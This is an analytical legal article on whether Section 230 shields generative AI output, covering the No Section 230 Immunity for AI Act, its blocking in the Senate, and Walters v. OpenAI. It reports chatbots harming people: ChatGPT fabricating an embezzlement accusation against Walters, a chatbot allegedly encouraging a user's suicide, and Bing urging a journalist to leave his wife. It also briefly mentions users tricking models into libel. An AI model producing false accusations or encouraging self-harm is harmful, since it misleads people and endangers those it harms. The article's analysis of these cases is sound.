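# The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act and whether Section 230 protects chatbot output

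## What Section 230 protects and how courts apply it

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would withhold that protection in cases involving generative AI. The term refers to systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. People often claim either that the existing law already shields AI companies from suits over what their chatbots write or that it plainly cannot. Testing either claim starts with the text of the 1996 law and thirty years of court decisions, nearly all of them about content that people wrote.

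Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, was the publisher of an allegedly libellous post on one of its message boards. Prodigy deleted some posts for offensiveness and "bad taste", and the court took this as editorial control over the rest, although Prodigy said it could not read all of the more than 60,000 posts it received each day. Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled for CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried. After these rulings, the safe course for a service was to moderate nothing. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some material without becoming liable for whatever they missed, according to *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). That case is a leading decision on the law's limits from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

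### The three-part test

Most of the protection comes from one sentence, subsection (c)(1). It covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", and it forbids courts to treat that provider or user "as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview by Congress's own research staff, breaks this into three conditions. A defendant needs all of them:

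1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. The information came from another information content provider.

Defendants can usually meet the first requirement, that they provide or use an interactive computer service. The statute defines such a service as, roughly, anything that gives multiple users access to a computer server, and courts have applied the term to Google, Facebook, Craigslist, web hosts, broadband companies, employers and public libraries. The law also protects users of these services. California's Supreme Court applied it to an individual who had posted someone else's article on a message board. Under the text, a blogger who hosts readers' comments has the same protection as Meta, although people often describe Section 230 as a privilege of large technology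 companies.

The second condition depends on what the plaintiff says the defendant should have done. In *Zeran v. America Online*, the first appeals court decision on the subject, an anonymous user posted an advertisement for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one then appeared. The court held in 1997 that the law barred Zeran's suit, even though AOL knew about the advertisements, because deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content is part of a publisher's role.

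A claim can survive Section 230 if it rests on a duty unrelated to policing users' posts. The Ninth Circuit let a suit proceed against the maker of Snapchat over a "speed filter" that allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the company could have fixed the filter without changing anything its users wrote. The court also let a plaintiff sue Yahoo for breaking a promise to take material down.

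Courts apply Section 230 to each claim separately, so some claims in a lawsuit can survive while others are barred. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), a non-precedential Ninth Circuit ruling of 3 November, a woman had sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. The judges held that Section 230 barred her claims that Meta failed to ban traffickers, failed to verify ages and identities, failed to warn users, and ran recommendation algorithms that connected traffickers with victims. Her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate tool for reporting trafficking survived, because Meta could improve such a tool without necessarily having to monitor what users post.

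The third condition depends mainly on subsection (f)(3), which defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in whole or in part", one piece of content can have two providers, and a company can be a protected service for one sentence on a page and an unprotected provider of the next. Those words are also why generated output raises a new question.

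### Removing content, and the exceptions

Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects a service that voluntarily acts "in good faith" to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. The good-faith requirement limits this protection. One trial court refused to dismiss a suit by a search-optimisation company that alleged Google had dropped its sites from search results because the company was cutting into Google's revenue.

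Defendants often rely on (c)(1) for removals as well, and (c)(1) has no good-faith requirement. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* describes one such case, in which a Canadian news site sued for breach of contract after Meta cancelled its Facebook account. The site lost because Meta had acted as a publisher.

Subsection (e) then lists the laws that Section 230 leaves alone:

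- **Federal criminal law.** Prosecutors can charge a service with any federal crime. Most courts read this exception as covering prosecutions only, so a private plaintiff cannot use it to bring a civil suit built on a criminal statute.
- **Intellectual property law.** A copyright owner, for instance, meets no obstacle in Section 230. Courts disagree about whether state intellectual property laws count too.
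- **Consistent state law.** States can enforce laws that are compatible with Section 230. It overrides the others, including most state criminal laws that conflict with it.
- **Communications privacy law**, meaning the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws.
- **Sex trafficking law**, which Congress added in 2018. This covers certain state prosecutions, and also victims' civil suits where the underlying conduct violates the federal criminal ban.

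The trafficking exception is narrower than it may sound. In *Doe v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit barred a civil trafficking claim, among other claims, without discussing the exception.

### Material contribution

A service loses its protection for content it is responsible "in part" for developing. Almost any website does something to its users' posts, if only by arranging them, so courts must decide how large a part a service has to play before it loses protection. Most later courts have relied on the answer given in *Roommates.com*.

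The defendant ran a site that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Before using it, each subscriber had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and had to choose their preferences for a roommate on the same points, mostly from drop-down menus. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings each subscriber saw. Registration ended with an optional "Additional Comments" box, where people could write anything. Two fair-housing organisations sued, arguing that all of this violated federal and state laws against housing discrimination.

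The Ninth Circuit held that the questions were the company's own content because it had written them, so Section 230 did not apply to them. Subscribers had supplied the answers, but the company had forced them to answer and had written the options, so the court found it was a developer of the answers "at least in part". The court also denied protection to the search and email systems, because the company had designed them to filter listings by those same characteristics.

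The company was immune, however, for what subscribers wrote in the comment box, because it published their comments as written and had not told them what to say. This was true even of comments that demanded white roommates or ruled out Black Muslims, which were at least as plainly discriminatory as anything in the menus.

The court therefore concluded that a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Improving or organising the content in general is not enough, and neither is providing "neutral tools" such as an ordinary search engine. The judges reasoned that a broader definition of "develop" would eliminate the protection, while a narrower one would make the words "in part" meaningless. They did not decide whether the site had broken any housing law, and sent that question back to the trial court.

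Three of the eleven judges dissented in part. Judge Margaret McKeown objected that menus and search functions are basic parts of websites, and that the majority had left services with "no bright lines". Her objection has some force, because later courts have set the threshold in different places. The Tenth Circuit found in 2009 that a website had developed confidential telephone records by paying researchers to obtain them, even though it did not alter the records. The Sixth Circuit has said that merely encouraging unlawful posts is not a material contribution. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Facebook did not develop terrorist content by using algorithms to match it to interested users. Some courts have since begun to reconsider the law's scope, but the Ninth Circuit kept to the broad reading in *Doe v. Facebook*.

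### A false accusation on a forum

If a member of a local forum falsely writes that a named plumber stole jewellery from a customer, the plumber can sue that member. A suit against the forum's owner should fail because all three conditions hold: the forum is an interactive computer service, a defamation claim treats the owner as publisher, and someone else supplied the words. Under *Zeran*, the suit should still fail if the plumber complained to the owner in writing and the owner did nothing. It should also fail if the owner corrected the post's spelling or trimmed it for length.

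Now suppose the member had written only that some jewellery went missing around the time of the plumber's visit, and the owner rewrote this to say that the plumber stole it. The owner has supplied what makes the post defamatory, so the plumber can sue the owner. (The court in *Roommates.com* gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art.) The case is harder if the owner only puts an already false accusation into livelier prose. The accusation was defamatory before the edit, so the argument would be about whether the new wording made it worse.

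Losing the protection would not mean the owner loses the case, because the plumber would still have to prove defamation. The owner would also still be protected for every other post on the forum.

### Early dismissal and *California v. Meta*

Much of Section 230's practical value comes from its ability to end a lawsuit early. A defendant can raise it in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start, assuming the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the motion fails, the parties move on to discovery, where they exchange documents and take testimony, and perhaps to trial. Even a forum owner who would eventually win has to pay legal fees along the way, and so might sensibly delete a post after the first threatening letter.

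The best-known statement of this worry is in *Roommates.com*, where the majority wrote that close cases should go in favour of immunity, or websites would "face death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cistulli argues in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a law-review comment about start-ups, that young companies have the most to fear because so many lawsuits could quickly overwhelm their resources.

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened this part of the law. Thousands of lawsuits, from individuals, school districts and state attorneys general, allege among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to verify users' ages. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others go ahead. Meta appealed immediately.

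The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, and dismissed an appeal brought before final judgment. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. There is a narrow exception for rulings that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits of the case, which an appeals court could not effectively review later. The dispute was mainly about that last requirement. An immunity from suit meets it because a trial destroys the right not to face trial, whereas an appeals court can still give effect to a defence to liability after the trial.

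Cope (2026) sets out the critics' case in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. One objection rests on the text of subsection (e)(3), which separately provides that "no cause of action may be brought" and that "no liability may be imposed" under an inconsistent state law. If the law only protected against liability, the first phrase would seem to add nothing.

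In the opinion as FindLaw reproduces it, the court answers that the first phrase may be meant to cover suits for injunctions and the second to cover orders by state agencies, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. The judges more or less concede that this is partly guesswork about what Congress meant. Their stronger point is that Supreme Court precedent treats a statutory right to avoid trial as rare and generally expects Congress to state it explicitly. Congress did so in the PREP Act, under which makers of emergency medical products are "immune from suit and liability", but Section 230 has no such words.

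EFF also points to *Roommates.com*, where the majority said that the law must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 opinion cites that case several times but does not discuss this sentence. It says only that the court had used the word "immunity" "somewhat loosely" in the past, and that no earlier decision had settled whether a defendant can appeal at once. That seems right, at least for *Roommates.com*, which was an ordinary appeal after a dismissal, so the court did not have to decide when a losing defendant may appeal. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have directly decided the question, reached the same answer in 2016.

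Commentators disagree about how much the Ninth Circuit's ruling changes. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), thinks it guts the law and notes that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now move forward. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, describes a narrower result in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). It says the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims, and the companies must wait until the case ends to appeal that question.

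Masnick's title is an overstatement. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a case at the start, and in *Doe v. Facebook*, three months later, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of most of the claims. A defendant can also ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, though the judge refused when Meta asked earlier in the litigation. The burden falls on services with close cases, which trial judges are most likely to get wrong. Without permission to appeal early, such a service now has to pay for discovery, and possibly a trial, before an appeals court will consider whether Section 230 protected it.

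## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its defeat in the Senate

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S.1993 on 14 June 2023. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, is about a page long. It would add two paragraphs to Section 230: another exception in subsection (e) and a definition of generative AI in subsection (f).

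### What the text would change

The exception, new paragraph (e)(6), covers any civil claim or criminal charge under federal or state law. Federal prosecutors could already bring charges despite Section 230, so in practice the exception would affect civil suits and state prosecutions.

The exception applies only where the defendant is the provider of an interactive computer service. The bill would leave users' protection alone.

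The conduct underlying the claim must also involve "the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. A company provides generative AI when it offers the public a chatbot, and uses it when, for instance, it has a model summarise customer reviews.

If these conditions were met, the defendant could no longer rely on Section 230, except for subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material.

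New paragraph (f)(5) defines generative AI as an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of what it did in a particular case. The bill doesn't define "novel" or "artificial intelligence".

The bill would not create a right to sue. A parent whose child was harmed after talking to a chatbot would still have to bring and prove a claim under some other law, such as negligence or product liability. The bill also would not set any safety standards for AI companies.

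The sponsors' announcement made the bill sound larger than it was. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023) lists two effects: the bill would strip immunity from AI companies, and it would "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue them. The second effect simply follows from the first, and only for people who already have a claim that Section 230 would otherwise block. Axios' *First look*, a report on the bill's introduction, presented the second effect as a separate provision that would "also allow people to sue".

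The announcement also says the bill would "clarify" the law, which suggests that Section 230 never covered generative AI, whereas "strip" and the word "waive" in the bill's formal title suggest that it does. The sponsors did not have to choose between these readings, because no court had yet ruled on the question, but the difference affects how to interpret their later statements about who can sue.

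### The objection to the drafting

In the earlier example, a forum member falsely writes that a named plumber stole jewellery. If the forum used an AI system to translate posts into Spanish and the plumber sued the owner over both versions, it would be open to argument whether Section 230 protected the owner for the translation. Under current law, the owner would still be protected for the English post.

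Under S.1993, the plumber could argue that the conduct underlying his claim was publishing the accusation in two languages, and that this conduct involved generative AI. If the judge agreed, the owner would lose protection for the English post too. The plumber could make the same argument if the forum had used AI to summarise the discussion or to caption a video containing the accusation.

A judge could instead treat the post and the translation as separate claims, only one of which involves AI. That is probably the better reading, since AI had no part in publishing the original, but the bill's wording does not require it. S.1993 would remove immunity if the conduct involved generative AI, even where the service did not help to make the content unlawful, which is the question under the material contribution test.

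TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organised a letter to the Senate's leaders that made this complaint at length. TechFreedom counted thirteen organisations as signatories, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter December 11 2023* (2023) argues that the bill would expose services to lawsuits over content that AI did nothing to make unlawful.

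Their best example is a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has an AI production tool sing them. The musician supplied every defamatory word, but the song clearly involves the provision of generative AI, so the tool's maker could not invoke Section 230 if the defamed person sued. The bill's text supports this reading and does not distinguish this case from one in which the AI invents the libel.

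The signatories' argument about content moderation is also strong. If a service uses a model such as GPT-4 to decide which posts to remove, and a user sues over a removal, the conduct underlying the claim is the removal, which AI carried out. The service could then rely only on (c)(2)(A), which requires good faith. Whether the service acted in good faith depends on the facts, so a judge often cannot settle the question on a motion to dismiss. The signatories add that nobody knows how to establish the good faith of an AI system. They suspected that the sponsors might want this result, and Hawley later complained on the Senate floor that people cannot sue social media companies for censoring them.

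The signatories go too far at the start of the letter, where they warn that the bill would effectively make any website or app that uses AI liable for nearly everything posted on it. They later argue that merely offering predictive text could have that effect. Predictive text may well fit the bill's definition of generative AI, but the bill also requires a link between the AI and the conduct in the lawsuit. If a post's author never used autocomplete, the site's offering it would not obviously create that link. A site that lost Section 230 immunity also would not automatically be liable.

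The signatories make a better version of this point, about cost. A plaintiff who plausibly alleged that AI had some role in a post could get past a motion to dismiss and into discovery, even if the allegation later turned out to be wrong. The service would often be unable to disprove the allegation, because users can copy text from an AI tool and post it without saying where it came from.

Their other main concern was state law. In March 2023 a member of the Texas House introduced a bill to make online services civilly liable for letting Texans see information that helps them obtain elective abortions. Section 230 would have blocked that law. If S.1993 had been in force, Texas could have applied its law wherever generative AI was involved. Services could still have raised a First Amendment defence, but that is slower and less certain.

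The letter also points out an odd result of leaving users' protection alone. Someone who tricked ChatGPT into writing a libel and then reposted it might keep Section 230 protection while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced a lawsuit. But that person is arguably responsible "in part" for creating the libel, and so has no protection to keep. The difference in treatment would mostly benefit people who shared the text but had no role in creating it.

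The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, made a more alarming case in two commentaries. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. The user intended the libel, "but the AI company would be liable too". No safeguard stops every such request, so R Street argues that AI companies could not operate at all and the United States would lose ground to China. This argument assumes that Section 230 keeps these companies in business, which was and still is disputed. It also does not address whether the company would meet the legal requirements for defamation, such as fault.

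R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* is weaker still. Some of its examples are fair. If Grammarly's AI rewrote a libellous article about Taylor Swift, for instance, Section 230 would no longer stop Swift from suing Grammarly. But R Street also claims that Google "would be liable for tax fraud" if its Gemini model corrected the grammar in a dishonest return, even if Google did not know the return was false. Section 230 has never protected anyone from federal tax charges, so the bill could not change that. R Street also says smartphone makers would face liability for every photograph because phone cameras now use AI, but Section 230 does not seem to protect a phone maker from claims over a photograph that nobody has put online.

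### The sponsors' case

Hawley and Blumenthal argued that Congress had let social media companies escape responsibility for the harm they caused and should not do the same for AI. Blumenthal said that AI companies should answer for the business decisions they make as they develop products. Hawley's favourite comparison was with Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder after people sued.

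The bill's text supports the core of this claim. If a chatbot itself writes the harmful words, S.1993 would remove Section 230 as a possible defence. Victims would benefit even if Section 230 does not cover chatbots, because they would no longer have to spend time and money establishing that. But the sponsors could have achieved the same thing with an exception limited to claims about AI output. Their public statements, nearly all about chatbots and deepfakes, do not explain why the bill should also reach a user's own post.

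Hawley also said the bill would treat technology companies equally, making them "liable like any other company". Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* objects that Section 230 gives technology companies no special treatment now, and that the bill would give less protection to those that use AI. The objection is right for third-party posts. If two forums carried the same libel, the one with an AI translation feature might be the only one exposed to a suit. Hawley's comparison with ordinary manufacturers is much more natural for text that a company's own chatbot composes.

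### The exchange of 13 December 2023

Hawley first tried to pass the bill without a debate. Senate leaders can "hotline" a bill by asking senators' offices whether anyone would object to passing it, and Techdirt reported rumours of several such attempts in the days before 13 December. That day, Hawley went to the floor and asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection would block. According to the Congressional Record, he asked the Senate to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee and treat it as passed.

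He began by saying that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a journalist that he did not love his wife and should leave her. Another chatbot, he said, had asked a user, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?", and the user had killed himself. Hawley added that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year, almost 30 percent of them for anxiety or other mental health issues.

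The suicide is by far the more serious example, but it is difficult to know how much the chatbot contributed. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, had told senators in May that a language model "seems to have played a role" in what appears to be the same death, whereas Hawley said flatly that the man took the technology's advice. The Bing story offers no obvious grounds for a lawsuit, with or without Section 230. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already told Hawley at a September hearing that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). Hawley replied that he did not want children to be the company's guinea pigs.

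Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, then objected. He complained first that the committee had not considered the bill, amended it or heard testimony on its effects. He contrasted this with the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, which had 70 Senate cosponsors and extensive committee debate before it passed with two votes against.

His other reasons were about policy. He said that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times the investment in Chinese AI companies, and he wanted the United States to keep that lead. He agreed that Section 230 was "too broad", but he feared that repealing large parts of it would lead platforms to censor more. He preferred to withdraw the protection only from large companies that censor users, to give them a reason not to.

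Hawley asked how this fitted with Cruz's earlier view, as Hawley remembered it, that letting people sue technology companies might be the best way to deal with them. Cruz said he was still "quite open" to using liability, but in a targeted way. He did not want to let trial lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company" over AI. Hawley answered that equal treatment was itself a reasonable target, and that parents who got into court "may win; they may not".

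The two senators agreed that lawsuits can change how companies behave. They disagreed about whether to allow lawsuits generally and let the courts sort good claims from bad, or to have Congress first specify which conduct companies can be sued for. Cruz's approach would spare companies many weak suits, but it depends on Congress identifying the right conduct in advance and then passing a law. Neither senator questioned whether Section 230 protected AI companies.

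### Did the companies say that Section 230 does not cover them?

Hawley told the Senate that a parent whose child had received suicidal advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court because the government gives technology companies immunity. He also said he had asked every company witness before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covers them for AI, and "they all said no."

These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the companies do not claim the protection, it is not clear what stops the parent from suing. Hawley answered that the bill would test whether the companies meant what they said. This is reasonable, since a company's lawyers might later raise a defence that its chief executive had disclaimed in a hearing. That possibility is a reason to rule out the defence by law, but it does not show that parents could not sue in December 2023.

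The record of the best-known hearing, on 16 May 2023, only partly supports what Hawley said about the witnesses. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham was the one who put the question to the two company witnesses:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework". When Graham asked again whether OpenAI was claiming any such protection, he said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that."
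- Christina Montgomery of IBM did not say no. She replied that IBM was not a platform company and had long argued for making Section 230 protection depend on reasonable care.

Marcus, who did not represent a company, said near the end that nobody knew whether Section 230 applied. The Judiciary subcommittee held further hearings on AI that year, and Hawley did not say which hearing he meant. If he meant this one, he was right about Altman but wrong about IBM, and he had not asked the question himself.

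Axios fairly described the mood at the May hearing as an apparent consensus that, as a matter of policy, Section 230 should not apply to AI. Altman told Graham that he lacked the legal expertise to say whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue under current law.

Hawley's remarks in May are harder to reconcile with his speech in December. When he proposed letting people sue AI companies, Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied, "Well, you're not protected by Section 230", and explained that there was no federal right of action, meaning a federal law that would let people harmed by generative AI bring a claim. The bill he introduced four weeks later dealt with Section 230, which he had said was not the obstacle, and did not include a right of action.

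### What happened to the bill

The Senate did not vote on the bill on 13 December, although some accounts describe a vote. Cohen (2023) wrote in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote* that the Senate "shot down" the bill, but also explained that Cruz objected to a request for unanimous consent. Tech Policy Press's tracker entry, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), likewise records that the Senate "rejected" the motion. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) and an announcement by Hawley's staff both correctly described the bill as "blocked" and named Cruz.

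The episode is weak evidence of what the Senate thinks of the bill, because one senator objected and the other 99 did not have to take a position. Techdirt, which opposed the bill, had heard that no Democrat was interested in objecting.

After the objection, the bill stayed in the Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *US SB1993* (2023) lists only one action, the bill's referral to that committee on the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

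Later bills approach AI liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a defective one harms them, which is close to the right of action Hawley had described to Altman. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the following month, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, with criminal penalties for some chatbots that sexually exploit minors or encourage them to kill themselves. In December 2025 Durbin and Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years, which would end the protection for users' posts along with any protection for AI output. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as S.1993 did.

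## Arguments for and against protecting what a chatbot writes

OpenAI's chatbot produced a false statement about the radio host Mark Walters thirteen days before Sam Altman told senators that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI. Walters sued OpenAI in what Gibson Dunn (2025), the company's law firm, calls the first case of its kind against an AI developer. Section 230 seems to have played no part in the result, but the facts are unusually well documented, so they make a good test of the arguments on both sides.

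### The false accusation against Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to summarise a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had sued Washington State's attorney general over an investigation into the group. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the chat logs. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat, gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations.

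ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, which was true of the version Riehl was using. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit that did not exist, in which SAF accused its treasurer of embezzlement. He tried once more, and the output named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

Walters, a friend of Riehl's, hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. He had never been SAF's treasurer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him. Riehl searched online for the accusation, found nothing, and called the head of SAF, who told him it was "completely made up". Riehl never published it. The next day Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and ChatGPT did not mention Walters.

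Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court that June. In January 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case without giving reasons in the order, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Her decision, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, rests on three independent grounds, all from defamation law.

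Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended.

Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make false statements, and Cason answered that holding OpenAI liable for this would be "strict liability, not negligence". Because Walters is a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he had no evidence of either.

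The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman, an internet law professor, thinks that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, few lawsuits of this kind could succeed. The ruling probably does not establish that disclaimers alone are enough, because it relies heavily on what Riehl knew. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the real tests to come from cases where people rely on a false output or spread it widely.

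None of this is about Section 230. OpenAI did not list the law among its authorities in its 2023 motion to dismiss or its 2024 brief, and Goldman does not mention it when describing the ruling. A defendant with three good defences has little reason to add a contested fourth, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it thought the law did not apply.

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI (2023) argued that users own what they generate with ChatGPT and take "ultimate responsibility" for anything they publish, so showing Riehl a draft was not publication. This resembles the claim that the user is the information content provider, but OpenAI made the argument under Georgia defamation law, not Section 230. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that the judge accepted a publication argument, but Goldman and Tedone do not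 list one among the grounds for the ruling.

Press coverage can also cause confusion about which kind of immunity is at issue. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) concerns a brief from a New York University law clinic, which feared that OpenAI's arguments would give AI companies "categorical immunity from defamation claims". The clinic meant immunity through defamation law itself, not Section 230.

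### The case against protection

If OpenAI had raised Section 230, the parties would have disputed the third condition, that someone else provided the information. OpenAI built the system that composed the sentence about Walters, and nobody is known to have made the accusation before. OpenAI therefore seems to have been responsible for the sentence at least "in part", as the statute puts it.

In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, the law professor Eugene Volokh reaches the same result through the material contribution test. He argues that a program that makes an accusation "out of text that entirely lacks such accusations" has supplied what makes the output unlawful.

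One argument for protection is that a language model only rearranges other people's words, because it chooses each word using patterns in its training data. Volokh answers that people do this too. Section 230 protects him if he reposts someone else's defamatory article on his blog, but not if he assembles single words from many different web pages into a new libel, because he has then created the defamatory statement. He sees no reason to give an AI company more protection.

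*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Lemley, 2024) gives a technical reason to agree. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley, another law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley attributes such errors to how language models work, not to bad inputs. Models learn to imitate their training text and generally do not copy it, so they can produce a plausible accusation that appears nowhere in the data.

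Volokh also points out that Section 230 normally leaves the victim able to sue the person who wrote the post. If the law protected OpenAI here, Walters would have had nobody to sue, because Riehl had asked for a summary of a real document and had accused no one. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, considers whether the chatbot could count as the other provider, separate from the company that runs it. But the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and a program that a company owns and operates fits neither term well.

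Section 230's two authors both think it does not cover chatbots. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, told The Washington Post that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (*AI chatbots won't enjoy tech's legal shield, Section 230 authors say*, 2023). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said the law protects hosting and organising users' speech and was never about a company's own products.

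Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after they passed it. Still, Cox's opinion is interesting because it was not the most convenient one for the industry, even though he sits on the board of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. The two men later sounded a little less certain, at least in the headline of their September 2023 Fortune article, which described AI as "uncharted territory" (Wyden and Cox, 2023).

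People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch for the same view, with less justification. In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a woman killed in an Islamic State attack sued over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, Gorsuch was restating what he took to be the family's argument. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it "is not protected". He then added, "Let's assume that's right", and asked what would follow for YouTube. The family's lawyer replied that this was not their theory.

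The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented this assumption as law, and the newspaper repeated the mistake when it reported on S.1993. Gorsuch's remark suggests that he found the distinction plausible, but the Court ended the case with a short unsigned opinion that did not decide what Section 230 covers.

Justice Gorsuch's point is more useful as an argument than as legal authority. He suggested that the Ninth Circuit's test in *Roommates.com*, which protected "neutral tools", might be mistaken because a neutral algorithm can now generate its own content. For example, OpenAI's model produced the accusation against Walters even though OpenAI had no bias against him.

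### The case for protection

The lawyer Jess Miers made the best-known argument for protecting chatbot output in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT writes only when a user prompts it and builds its answers from text that other people put on the internet. OpenAI does not ask for unlawful material and tries to block it. In her view, this makes the prompt box much like the "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates.com*, where the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site regardless of what subscribers typed in the box.

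She relied most on rulings about search engines. Courts had already protected Google for text that its software assembled automatically. The facts of one such case, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), are close to those of *Walters*. A search result for Colin O'Kroley's name showed a fragment of a legal index in which his own case appeared next to an unrelated one about indecency with a child. The shortened text seemed to connect him with the crime. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had created the false impression by cutting the text.

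In *Obado v. Magedson*, a New Jersey federal court applied the same reasoning to autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search. The plaintiff objected that Google's suggestions linked his name to crime. The court said the suggestions showed only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with those terms.

Miers also made the policy argument that developers need protection because a chatbot has to respond to whatever its users type. Without it, a developer would have to anticipate every harmful request, and people could bait a model into defaming them and then sue. This worry is reasonable, but Matt Perault, the policy scholar she was answering, shared it and still thought the statute did not cover ChatGPT. The worry may therefore be a better reason for Congress to write a new law than for courts to stretch the old one.

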